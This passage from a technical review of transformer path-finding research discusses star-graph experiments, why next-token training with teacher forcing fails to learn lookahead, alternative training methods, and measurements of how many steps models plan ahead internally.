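The first node is therefore hard to learn even without the cheat. Shortening the answer to one token makes a test cleaner to score, but the task is no easier to learn, because this removes the supervision from later tokens, which the cheat also makes useless.

### Reversing the path and hiding the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in two ways. First, they reversed the target path, so the answer in the example became 5, 8, 1, 7. As in the previous section's reversed control task, no step then requires lookahead.

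The second change, teacherless training, kept the original order but hid the answer. The model receives the question followed by a row of identical dummy tokens, and it has to predict the whole path from them. The targets are still 7, 1, 8, 5, but when the model predicts the 8, its input doesn't contain the 1. It gets the same dummy tokens in the test, so it never reads its own answer there. The method comes from *PaSS* (Monea, Joulin and Grave, 2023), which instead used it to make text generation up to 30% faster by having a model draft several tokens in parallel.

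The table shows the share of paths that each model got entirely right. Bachmann and Nagarajan report results on the graph with m = 9 only for teacherless training.

| Graph | Training | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, m = 4 | reversed | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| | teacherless | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| k = 2, m = 9 | teacherless | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| k = 2, m = 19 | reversed | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
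| | teacherless | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k = 5, m = 4 | reversed | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| | teacherless | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| k = 10, m = 4 | reversed | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| | teacherless | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| k = 20, m = 4 | reversed | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| | teacherless | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reversal worked in every case except for the two models trained from scratch on graphs with twenty arms. The models can therefore read a shuffled edge list and follow it backwards for 19 nodes. But a reversed path is a kind of written reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether a model can learn to take the same steps internally.

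Reversal also requires knowing which order makes the task easy. Nagarajan and colleagues describe tasks that they argue are not easy in any order. In one, the model has to name three nodes that are all connected to each other in a graph it has memorised. Whichever node it names first, it has to take the other two into account when choosing it.

Teacherless training succeeded in only 5 of the 18 combinations of model and graph. In most of the others, the models could not fit even their training data. They scored 0% instead of 1/k because a model without the forward lookup can't reliably complete an arm, even a wrong one. Hu and colleagues similarly found that teacherless training succeeded on graphs with two arms of four nodes but failed on graphs with more arms or longer ones.

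The cases where teacherless training succeeded, though, are the best evidence for the explanation. The graphs, questions and target paths were the same as in standard training, and only the revealed answer tokens were missing. GPT-2 large went from guessing to at least 97.8% accuracy on three of the shapes in the first table. To do this, it had to work out the arm internally before outputting the first node, which is the lookahead the task was meant to require.

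The order in which the model learned the nodes supports the same conclusion. On graphs with five arms, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal and last for the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the model begins with the node next to the goal, which it can find with one lookup, and then extends the route backwards. The experiment does not show why GPT-2 large succeeded on graphs where GPT-Mini failed, because GPT-2 large was both bigger and already trained on text.

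### An error at the first step

The accumulating errors described in the first section can occur at any point in an answer, but on star graphs the model goes wrong at the first choice and its later steps are nearly perfect. To check this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-Mini on graphs with arms of various lengths, supplied the correct first node and let the model generate the rest. Its accuracy hardly fell, even on paths of 40 nodes. Conversely, a model that chose the correct next node 99% of the time at every step, including the first, would have learned to look ahead but would still often fail on long paths.

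Bachmann and Nagarajan say that checking and backtracking can correct occasional slips but can't fix a model that never learned the route. That claim is too strong for the star graph. A program could check whether the path ends at the goal and, if not, have the model generate another. If the model picks one of the k arms evenly at random, this would take k attempts on average. But the search would happen in the written attempts, and the model would still have no lookahead. The method would also become impractical on graphs with many forks, since 20 two-way forks in a row would take about a million attempts on average.

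### The conjecture about stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about novels rests on the same mechanism. They illustrate it with a plot outline. Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex but fails, and as he is dying he reveals that he was a double agent. The king had ordered the attack, and Bob failed on purpose, to keep the king's trust while passing secrets to Alex.

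The writer of such a story needs to have the explanation in mind when writing the betrayal. During training, however, a model predicts the explanation with both the betrayal and the confession already in its input, and it can infer much of the explanation from them. The conjecture is that this inference plays the same role as the edge lookup, so the model learns to explain a betrayal it has already been given, while the betrayal itself looks arbitrary.

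Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a story can continue in many ways from almost any point, while each node in a star graph has exactly one successor after the first step. The forward lookup therefore predicts the rest of the path perfectly, and the model learns nothing more from the later nodes. In his online *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan accepts that the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, and that language does branch. He also expects models to solve the star graph if their training data mix graphs of different complexity, which is closer to the variety of ordinary text.

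The failure also depends on whether the model reads the graph from its prompt or has memorised it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise the edges of one very large star graph instead of giving them a new graph in each prompt. These models learned to find paths to arm ends that had not been goals in training.

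Nagarajan suggests that, in practice, next-token training may waste data and computation even when language models eventually learn the task. The 2024 paper includes one small experiment of this kind, on adding three-digit numbers. The first digit of a sum can depend on carries from the digits to its right, so writing the sum from left to right takes some lookahead. Teacherless training reached high accuracy with fewer samples than standard training, and standard training on reversed sums needed slightly fewer still.

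## Changing the task or the training to find the cause of the failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the star-graph failure to teacher forcing. Once a model can read each node off the correct previous one, it no longer learns the backward route from the later nodes. But their experiments also used a fixed training set, shuffled edges, a question placed after the graph, and graphs of a single shape, and any of these could have contributed. Later researchers changed some of these conditions and kept others fixed. Models trained on next-token prediction learned several of the altered tasks, in some cases with the Clever Hans cheat still available.

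### The order of the prompt

Frydenlund (2024) kept the arms at four nodes and varied the prompt layout and the type of model. Each setting had 2 million training graphs and 11 runs with different random seeds. A run succeeded if the model got at least 95% of whole paths right. The standard model was a six-layer decoder, a transformer in which each position can read only from earlier ones. In an encoder, positions can also read from later ones. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 11. "Repeated graphs" means that each training graph also appeared with another target.

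| Model | Prompt | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | edges shuffled, question first or last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder | arms kept together, question last | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder | arms kept together, question first | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Encoder for the prompt, decoder for the answer | edges shuffled, repeated graphs | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger encoder | edges shuffled | 11 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
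| Larger encoder | edges shuffled, repeated graphs | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

When the arms stay together, a model can solve the task by jumping back a fixed distance from the target, so those successes are not evidence of lookahead. With three to five arms and the question last, 27 of 33 runs failed to learn even this jump, and moving the question to the front fixed the problem. When the graph comes first, a decoder has to represent it before reading which arm matters. Part of the original test's difficulty was therefore unrelated to planning.

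Shuffled edges cause a further problem for a decoder. In the three-arm example, "8 5" comes first in the list, "7 1" fourth and "1 8" seventh. When the model reads "8 5", it hasn't yet read the edge that leads to 8. It can join the three edges only at "1 8", by looking back for the edge that leads into this one and the edge that continues it. Another shuffle would put these edges in a different order. Frydenlund proved that a decoder can represent a solution, but the solution needs separate rules for connecting edges that come earlier and those that come later.

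The better results of the encoder-only models suggest that one-way reading is part of the problem, but these models also trained differently, by filling in hidden answer tokens with a varying share of the other answer tokens visible. A model with the same training but separate encoders for the prompt and the answer succeeded in only 7 of 11 runs with two arms and 1 of 11 with three, even with repeated graphs. The successful encoder-only models did look ahead, since they could output the whole path in a single step as accurately as in several.

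Frydenlund (2025) tested the effect of one-way reading more directly by listing each arm's edges from the centre outwards, with edges from other arms in between. A decoder with ordinary next-token training learned the task with the edges in this order. The weak cue that remains in this order can't explain the success, because Frydenlund required more than 95% of whole paths to be right.

### Easier pieces of the same search

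The 2025 experiments used a small decoder with eight layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. Each setting had five runs, each trained on 100 million freshly generated samples. Frydenlund put the question first in the prompt and drew node labels from a pool no larger than the graph. With shuffled edges, next-token training still failed on graphs with two arms of four nodes. Fresh data and a better prompt were not enough, and Frydenlund then changed what the model learned from.

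| Change in training | Is the cheat still available? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or replace some earlier answer tokens | only where the previous node is intact | learned on small graphs |
| Let the question name any node on the arm | yes | learned on small graphs |
| Mix arm lengths | yes | learned |
| Mix numbers of arms | yes | no apparent benefit |
| Train on arms that fork in two, test on star graphs | at some steps | learned |
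| Train on arms that fork more widely | at some steps | mostly failed |
| Rank all the remaining path nodes at each step | for the next node only | learned |

Hiding answer tokens blocks the cheat and, as in teacherless training, lets the model learn parts of the backward route by predicting the later nodes. Replacing the 1 with a random label has a similar effect, because looking up an edge from the wrong label gives a wrong answer, which training penalises. But if only a middle node is missing, the model can also follow two edges forwards from the last visible node. Frydenlund does not settle whether learning this helps the model predict the first node.

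Changing the question does not remove the cheat. If the question contains 1 instead of 5, the model can copy the first node from the question. With 8, the model has to take one step back, and with 5 it has to take two. Mixing arm lengths similarly varies the distance between the answer and the target, from one step to several. Both changes keep the ordinary next-token loss, and the model is still given the correct earlier nodes.

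Ranking changes the loss instead. At the centre of the example, the model has to score 1 above 8, 8 above 5, and all three above nodes on the other arms. If s_a and s_b are the scores of two path nodes and a comes before b, the loss for that pair is

max(0, 1 − (s_a − s_b))

The loss is zero only if the earlier node scores at least one point higher than the later one. To rank 8 correctly at the centre, the model has to find it before seeing the 1. Ranking did better than two other ways of training on all the remaining nodes, one that weighted them equally and one that gave them fixed, decreasing weights.

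For forked arms, the answer listed every node of the arm, with the target last, so consecutive nodes in the answer were sometimes on different branches, with no edge between them. Where a fork had more than two branches, several continuations could be correct, and training rewarded equal probabilities for them. Frydenlund suspects that this taught the models to guess evenly among branches, as models that fail the star-graph task do.

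Each of these methods became unreliable as Frydenlund added or lengthened arms, and the largest planned sizes were only five arms and 14 nodes per arm. Frydenlund suspects that the number of arms and their length cause different problems.

Frydenlund calls the original problem supervision adulteration, meaning that extra information in the training input keeps the model from learning what the training targets were meant to teach. Here the input reveals the previous node, so the model doesn't learn the backward route. The star graph gives the model no other way to learn it, because the graph has only one choice, its shape never changes and the target is always at the end. On this account, the star graph is hard to learn because it is so minimal. A more complex task would usually contain easier versions of itself, so failure on the star graph is weak evidence about next-token prediction in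 general.

Frydenlund tried to fix the failure by having models list the first and last node of every arm, in an order set by the labels, before giving the path. For the example, the list might be 1–5, 3–0, 4–2. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could find the centre's neighbours and sort them, but they could not match a neighbour to the end of its arm, even though this involves no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arm, not planning. That depends on what counts as planning, because a model has to pass through 8 internally to write 5 directly after 1, and lookahead on the star graph requires this hidden chain of steps.

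### How much of the original claim survives

Frydenlund's results refute the claim that next-token training can't teach a decoder to solve star graphs. The strongest evidence comes from mixing lengths and varying targets, because these methods change only the training examples. Masking and ranking are weaker evidence. They work by restoring the supervision that Bachmann and Nagarajan said teacher forcing had removed, so their success partly confirms that diagnosis.

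The two accounts are closer than Frydenlund suggests. Bachmann and Nagarajan already made an exception for models with a head start on the backward route, and Nagarajan expected graphs of mixed complexity to be learnable. The main disagreement is about how far the failure extends. Frydenlund thinks it depends on unusual details of the star graph, while Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it also affects tasks such as writing stories. Experiments on small graphs can't settle this disagreement, but they make the conjecture less likely for tasks that come in many degrees of difficulty.

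Frydenlund's further claim that easier subtasks are necessary is too strong. Decoders learned the version that listed each arm's edges in order, even though every graph had the same shape and the cheat was available. In the 2024 experiments, a few models that read the prompt in both directions learned shuffled graphs of a fixed shape under teacher forcing. Trainin and colleagues also got decoders to learn star graphs of a fixed shape, using up to 50 million fresh samples and a loss that covered the prompt as well as the answer. Learning took far more samples when the loss covered only the answer, as in the original experiment. Easier subtasks clearly help, but Frydenlund acknowledges having no explanation for why they would be necessary.

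### A tree with a choice at every step

In a binary tree, a revealed node doesn't determine the next one, because each node before the target has two children. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* compares the tree task with one on a star graph that has two arms of four nodes, using similar models and three runs per setting. With next-token training, accuracy on the star graph stayed at 50% regardless of the number of training graphs, while accuracy on the tree rose with more data and with larger models.

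The tree removes the Clever Hans cheat, which the paper concludes is why models begin to learn planning from next-token training, but it also supplies easier subtasks. At the last fork, the model can copy the target from the question. At the fork before that, the correct child is the target's parent, so the model has to trace back one step from the target. Each earlier fork adds another step. Training only on the first node of a star graph also removes the cheat but offers no easier forks, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed at it. The progression from easy to hard forks is therefore a more likely reason for the improvement than the removal of the cheat.

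Memorisation may also have helped. The paper warns that a large model with about half a million training samples might memorise every possible problem on a small tree, in which case the test would contain nothing new. The results from limited data and small models are more reliable, and in those the tree was still harder to learn with next-token training than with training on several tokens at once.

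### A graph stored in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models, which memorised one large star graph, also learned by next-token prediction. They trained on the graph's edges in both directions and on producing the path to an arm's end when given only that end. Training included the full paths for 75% of the arms and only individual edges for the rest.

On graphs with 10,000 arms and about 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer found up to 100% of the paths it had not seen. Picking an arm at random would succeed 0.01% of the time. Training on the first node alone also worked, although it failed in the version of the task that gave the graph in the prompt.

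The models learned the nodes in no particular order, unlike models with teacherless training, so they did not seem to build the route backwards one step at a time. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a different solution in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each label in the model. The embeddings of nodes on the same arm became similar, even in models trained only on single edges. Such a model can find the first node by picking the neighbour of the centre whose embedding best matches the target's. This takes one comparison, however long the arm is. The models failed when the researchers froze the embeddings, which prevented this arrangement from forming.

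A model trained with teacher forcing can therefore learn to connect a distant target to the first step. The prompt version is harder because it assigns new labels to every graph, so training can't arrange the embeddings in advance. A model's success on a familiar map or family tree is poor evidence that it can search a new graph, because training may already have encoded many of the relevant connections in the embeddings.

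### Training on more than the next token

Multi-token prediction adds output heads that predict tokens further ahead. With two heads, the loss at position t is

−½ [log p₁(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t) + log p₂(x_{t+2} | x₁, …, x_t)]

At the centre of the example, the second head has to predict 8 before the model receives 1. It can do this by stepping back from 5, so this step gets its own training signal. After training, the model generates text with the first head alone, so any improvement comes from what the network learned and not from a different way of producing the answer.

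*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* traces how this might happen in a simplified two-layer model, using a graph with two arms of two nodes each. The prompt has ten tokens: four edges, then the target, then the start. The second head has to output the target, which is always one position before the end of the prompt. This trains the first layer to attend one position back. The second layer can then learn to find the target in the edge list. The first layer has already copied the token before the target to that position, and that token is the answer.

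With next-token training, the first layer gets misleading feedback. The untrained second layer averages over all ten positions, and the correct answer is somewhere in the edge list but never one position before the end. At the start of training, more attention to the previous position changes the expected score of the correct answer by an amount proportional to

1/648 − 1/100

This is negative, so training discourages the behaviour the solution requires. For positions further back, the corresponding amount is 1/648 + 1/400, which is positive, so training favours them.

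The proof covers a very easy case, since the answer on these graphs is always the node next to the target. It also restricts the second head to reading from the first layer. The paper tested the idea on an ordinary eight-layer transformer, using graphs with five arms of four nodes. With three-token training, the model attended mainly to the target in its third and fourth layers, whereas with next-token training it attended mainly to the start. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the evidence is only observational.

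The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues uses two networks. One reads the text so far, and the other reads a later part of the text backwards. From each pair of parts, the model learns to predict the token after the first part and the token before the second. If the second part is just 5, the token before it is 8, and if it is "8, 5", the token before it is 1, so the model is trained directly on the backward steps. The model is named after the belief state, a summary of the text so far that contains everything needed to predict the rest.

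Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, seek the same kind of summary with less computation. In next-latent prediction, a small extra network receives the transformer's final activations at one position, along with the next token, and must predict the activations at the next position. Because this network has no access to the edge list, the activations at the centre must already contain what is needed to continue after 1. The most compact way to do this is to work out the correct arm and store it. Teoh and colleagues found that smaller internal dimensions helped on star graphs, which fits this explanation. The extra network isn't needed after training.

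The table collects results on star graphs given in the prompt. The rows with 200,000 training graphs come from Teoh and colleagues, who used five seeds, and the other rows come from the multi-token paper.

| Graph | Training graphs | Training method | Whole paths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, m = 4 | 500,000 | next-token | 50% |
| | 500,000 | two-token | 100% |
| k = 5, m = 4 | 1 million | next-token | 20% |
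| | 1 million | three-token | 100% |
| | 200,000 | Belief State Transformer | solved |
| | 200,000 | next-latent | close to 100% |
| k = 2, m = 9 | 200,000 | Belief State Transformer | solved |
| | 200,000 | next-latent | close to 100% |
| k = 7, m = 6 | 200,000 | Belief State Transformer | began to fail |
| | 200,000 | next-latent | close to 100% |

On graphs with five arms, the next-token model got 97% of its training graphs right but only 20% of new ones, so it had memorised the answers. In the experiments of Teoh and colleagues, multi-token prediction did not solve all three graph shapes, although its furthest head predicted far enough ahead to reach the target from the centre. Their results for the Belief State Transformer also differ from those of Hu and colleagues, who used 50 labels instead of 100 and generated new graphs throughout training. A ranking of methods on star graphs can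 therefore depend on how the experimenter generates the data.

These methods also help on other tasks that reward lookahead. On satisfiability problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that make a formula true, the multi-token paper reports 10.4% for next-token training and 87.5% for seven-token training. On Countdown, where the model must use arithmetic to reach a given number, the gain was smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%. With a different Countdown set-up, Teoh and colleagues got 33.1% from next-token training, 42.3% from the Belief State Transformer, 57.3% from multi-token prediction and 58.7% from next-latent prediction.

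A training method that takes a model from guessing to near-perfect on star graphs may barely change its performance on ordinary language tasks. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text and compared them on standard benchmarks. Next-token training averaged 58.8%, multi-token prediction 58.7% and the best next-latent model 59.2%. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests and may require little planning.

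### More computation, or a different order of writing

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) uses latent lookahead training, which gives the model extra steps before it answers. The method feeds the model's final activations back into its input several times without turning them into words, and trains each of these hidden steps to predict a different upcoming token. Each step has access to the others, so the step that produces the first token can use their information about later tokens.

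| Task | Next-token | Extra blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The blank tokens account for only part of the improvement. They give the model a longer input to compute with, but don't require it to predict a different later token at each one. Greater depth doesn't explain the improvement, since the latent-lookahead model had two layers and a 32-layer model with next-token training reached just 80% on the small Sudokus. The maze result is weak, because the difference comes to six mazes in a test set of about 200. Noci and colleagues also added the method to existing language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and got mixed results on mathematics and logic. Success also doesn't show that the model can look ahead in a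 single forward pass, because it runs several times before producing its first word.

Diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones. If 1 and 8 are hidden but 5 is visible, the model can learn to find 8 by stepping back from 5. It uses the same step when it writes the path backwards from the target. Trainin and colleagues compared this approach with next-token training on nearly identical transformers, using ten seeds per setting. Both methods could learn the task, but as the graphs grew, the number of samples needed rose much faster for next-token training.

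The diffusion models' advantage disappeared when the researchers asked for only the first node, because the models could no longer write other nodes before it. It also disappeared when both kinds of model wrote the path in reverse, or when the prompt supplied the first step. The diffusion models were therefore no better at looking ahead internally. However, a model that can write the path in any order will not necessarily find the easy order. The encoder-only models in Frydenlund's 2024 experiments could also have started from the target, but they did not learn to.

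### Diagnosing a failed star graph

A designer whose model fails should first repeat the training with other seeds. Frydenlund tried varying the target under conditions close to the original ones, with a fixed training set, 100 labels and the question last, and only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Hu and colleagues had reported that the same method failed. At a 15% success rate, five runs would all fail 44% of the time. Even without that estimate, five failures in five runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a method that works in up to 45% of runs.

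The next thing to compare is accuracy on training graphs and on new ones. A model that does well only on the training graphs has memorised them, and the designer should generate new graphs throughout training. If accuracy on the first node stays at 1/k even then, changing one condition at a time can narrow down the cause:

- **Reverse the path.** If the model still fails, the trouble lies in reading or following the edges.
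- **Keep each arm's edges in order, with the arms interleaved.** If this helps, the shuffled order was part of the problem, probably because the model reads in one direction.
- **Vary the arm lengths or the target.** If the model now learns the original task too, it could do the search but had lacked easier examples.
- **Train on several future tokens, then generate one at a time.** If this helps, the network can represent the solution, and next-token training had failed to find it.

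If none of these changes helps, the model may have too few layers for the length of the arms, or it may need more training. Accuracy slightly above 1/k is a reason to continue training. Frydenlund separately records runs that beat chance by more than ten percentage points, because the models in those runs have begun to choose the right arm and would probably succeed with more of it.

If a model fails after training on star graphs of one shape, the result applies to that model, data and training method. It does not show that next-token prediction can't produce lookahead, and it is even weaker evidence about a large language model that learned from varied text. Frydenlund argues that researchers shouldn't use the star graph to evaluate new planning methods at all. That seems too strict if every method gets the same graphs, label pool and number of seeds, but researchers still need to test a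 method that does best on star graphs on tasks with more than one difficult choice.

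## Measuring how many steps a model can look ahead without writing them down

Researchers can also use star graphs to measure how far ahead a model looks, since longer arms require a longer search. In April 2026, Xu and colleagues did this to compare a tiny transformer with large commercial models. They lengthened the arms until each model could do no better than guess the first node. The models they trained could search three to five steps ahead, and GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt, reached seven.

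### The procedure

The model receives the shuffled edges, the centre and the target, and must output only the first node. Starting with arm length m = 3, Xu and colleagues train a separate copy of the model for each of five numbers of arms (k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10) and test each copy on new graphs of the shape it trained on. If at least one copy beats chance by their strict test, they say the model has latent planning capacity at depth m, and they repeat the process with m + 1. The last depth at which the model passes is its discovery ceiling.

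Each copy starts afresh and trains on a single depth. A copy that trains on five-node arms never sees arms with three or four nodes, so it can't learn an easy search first and then extend it.

Xu and colleagues count an arm of m nodes as m steps because a search from the target back to the centre crosses m edges. However, identifying the arm's first node takes only m − 1 lookups.

| Model | Training examples per copy | Greatest m above chance |
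|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version), prompt without examples | none | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt with three solved examples | none | 7 |

Qwen 2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer, yet it reached the same depth. Size made more difference to the number of arms a model could handle. At m = 3, the small transformer failed on graphs with ten arms, which Qwen 2.5-7B solved perfectly.

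OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so its scores come from prompting alone. Because fine-tuning always did at least as well as prompting on the other language models, Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn.

### Learning in two stages

The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which raised its accuracy on new graphs to 1/k. At depth m = 3, accuracy stayed at that level for a while and then jumped to almost 100%. At m = 4, accuracy never rose above 1/k, and the loss kept falling on the training graphs while rising on new ones, so the model was memorising its training set.

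We would expect the abrupt jump if a partly correct search earns no reward. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about trial and error, a learner with ten candidate operations faces 100 possible chains at m = 3 and 1,000 at m = 4. It might find the right chain by chance among 100 but not among 1,000. The learning curves fit this argument, but they don't test it directly.

Too many arms caused a different failure. More arms slowed the first stage, and with ten the small transformer did not complete it. Its skill was slightly negative, meaning it often named a node that was not a neighbour of the centre. The fine-tuned language models always completed the first stage and failed only in the second.

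Xu and colleagues also tried larger versions of the small transformer, with up to 32 layers, eight attention heads or 512 dimensions. None learned the task at m = 4, and some did worse than the original at m = 3. For example, the versions with eight heads or 512 dimensions didn't learn graphs with five arms, which the original had learned. A shortage of layers therefore can't explain the failure at m = 4, since the 32-layer model had many more layers than the search has steps.

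### Signs of a backward search

To find out whether the small transformer followed the arms outwards or traced back from the target, Xu and colleagues looked at its attention weights, which show how much the final position draws on each earlier one. They calculated a backtracking ratio:

ratio = attention to the edges of the target's arm / attention to all edges

A model that attends equally to every arm has a ratio of 1/k. At m = 4, where the model failed, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for the five values of k, almost exactly 1/k. At m = 3, with three to five arms, the ratios were well above 1/k. In the clearest cases, graphs with four and five arms, the early layers attended to the target and later layers attended to edges successively nearer the centre.

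On graphs with two arms, the ratio stayed near one half even though the model solved them. The model may have followed just one arm, a shortcut that is reliable only when k = 2. All of this evidence is observational, so to show that the model relies on the backward route, an experimenter would have to block that attention and check whether the answer changes.

When Xu and colleagues tested large fine-tuned models on arms longer than those in their training data, skill sometimes fell well below zero. Many wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm but beyond the first node. For Qwen 2.5-7B these made up 95% of all errors, though the exact share may be off because the paper's formula for this category uses the number of arms where it seems to need their length. Models that had only learned to guess a neighbour never showed this pattern.

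Suppose the target's arm is 7-1-8-5-12 and the model always goes back exactly two steps from the target. It outputs 8, which is on the right arm but one node short of the correct answer, 1. Qwen 2.5-7B may have learned such a fixed count, since it trained at m = 3 and did not beat chance at m = 4. The models trained on longer arms must have learned something more flexible, because they were nearly perfect on shorter arms too, where a fixed count would have overshot the first node.

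### Finding a strategy and executing it

The same tests on unfamiliar arm lengths separate the ability to find a search strategy during training from the ability to execute it. For each model, Xu and colleagues took the copy trained on the hardest shape the model had learned almost perfectly, and tested it at every depth from 3 to 10 without further training. Qwen 3-32B had trained only on arms of five nodes, but it stayed above chance up to m = 8. Copies trained directly on arms of six to eight nodes never rose above guessing, so these networks could carry out a search that they could not learn from examples of that length. The paper gives eight as the overall limit, but it also reports that GPT-4o stayed above chance at four steps beyond its training depth, which implies a limit of nine.

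The control experiment provides further evidence. When the models learned to write the path backwards before answering, the language models handled arms of twenty nodes, and even the small transformer solved most shapes, though it failed on some with five or ten arms.

Xu and colleagues then removed the written steps gradually, a method called implicit chain of thought. In the three-arm example, the small transformer would first learn to write "5, 8, 1", then "8, 1" and finally just "1". With two arms, it learned to output the first node alone at depths up to m = 6, twice the depth it had reached unaided. With three or more arms, it still got no further than m = 3, and at m = 7 it gave no correct answers. The model could therefore learn to carry out the strategy without writing the steps, but only on the simplest graphs.

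The distinction also reconciles results that seem to contradict each other. Xu and colleagues report that the small transformers Saparov and colleagues trained on an even mix of lookahead values searched almost perfectly to a depth of at least 15 in a single forward pass. A deeper search only repeats the same operation, so a model that has learned to go back one step can extend this to two, then three. Frydenlund's success with mixed arm lengths fits the same explanation. The transformer architecture therefore allows a much deeper search than a model tends to learn when trained on a single depth.

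The success that Xu and colleagues report at m = 3 doesn't contradict the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024, although Xu and colleagues present it that way. The shortest arms in 2024 had four nodes (a path length of 5 in that paper's notation, which counts the centre), and the small transformer of 2026 failed on those too. The results do differ at m = 4, where GPT-2 large failed in 2024 even when it trained on the first node alone, while Qwen 3-8B and the larger models succeeded.

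### How firm the ceiling is

Some of the results look more like luck than a fixed limit. At m = 5, GPT-4o learned graphs with two, three, five and ten arms but scored at chance with four. Qwen 3-32B learned those with four and five arms and failed on the rest. There is no obvious reason for four arms to be harder than both three and five. The previous section described training methods that worked with some random seeds and not others, and Xu and colleagues give one score for each shape. If a run at m = 6 had a 20% chance of success, all five runs would still fail about a third of the time.

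The amount of data may also matter. The small transformer was trained on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times, whereas the decoders that learned a fixed shape in Trainin and colleagues' experiments were trained on fresh samples throughout. Xu and colleagues think more data would be unlikely to help, because performance falls from near-perfect to chance when the arms grow by one node. But performance would also drop sharply if each extra step multiplied the number of samples needed.

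It is unclear how much of the pretrained models' strategy came from fine-tuning. GPT-4o was already above chance at m = 4 before any training on the task, and it reached m = 5 with only 100 examples. Those examples may have improved a search method it had already learned from ordinary text, which contains problems of many depths. So training at a single depth rules out a gradual build-up only in the small transformer.

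GPT-5.4's scores don't show a sharp ceiling. The table gives its average skill over the five values of k, with 100 test graphs for each.

| m | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.09 | above chance |
| 8 | −0.02 | not above chance |

When scores fall gradually like this, the measured limit depends on the threshold. At m = 6 without examples, GPT-5.4 fails because its score on graphs with ten arms corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 100, one fewer than it needed. Over all five values of k, however, its scores correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. The difference is seven standard errors, so the model was clearly looking ahead on some of these graphs. To find out whether a model has any ability to look ahead, a designer can pool the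 results or use more test graphs. If the model needs to be reliable, a better criterion is a skill near 1, which GPT-5.4 reached only with examples and only up to m = 4.

### Two other measures of horizon

On ordinary text there is no m to adjust, so researchers have looked for other ways to measure how far ahead a model plans. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure how much of a model's computation on the prompt relates to tokens it will write later. They collect the activations across the whole prompt, and separately the final activation from which the model predicts each later token. A second network compresses each collection into one code from a fixed list. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

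I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

A is the code for the prompt, and B is the code for a later token. The result is zero if the two are independent, and it grows as one provides more information about the other.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied this to small transformers trained on different tasks. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On path-finding, it stayed high along the route. For routes with two intermediate nodes, the prompt code was more informative about the second node than about the first. They suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

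That pattern is weak evidence of a long search, because the second node is next to the goal and a single lookup would find it. The prompt also contains the edges, so activations on the prompt could contain information about the route before the model has chosen one. The decoy routes in the graphs partly address this problem, because activations that only stored the edges should contain about as much information about a decoy as about the correct route the model did not write.

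| Training | Route | Information on unused correct route ÷ decoy | Whole paths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| next-token | 2 intermediate nodes | 7.60 | 92% |
| multi-token | 2 intermediate nodes | 6.29 | 88% |
| next-token | 4 intermediate nodes | 1.45 | 60% |
| multi-token | 4 intermediate nodes | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratios are all above 1, so the models distinguished routes that reach the goal before they wrote anything. The advantage shrinks on longer routes, where the search is harder. The measure can't be used to count how many steps a model looks ahead, because its values depend on how many codes the compression allows. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare these values only within one experiment.

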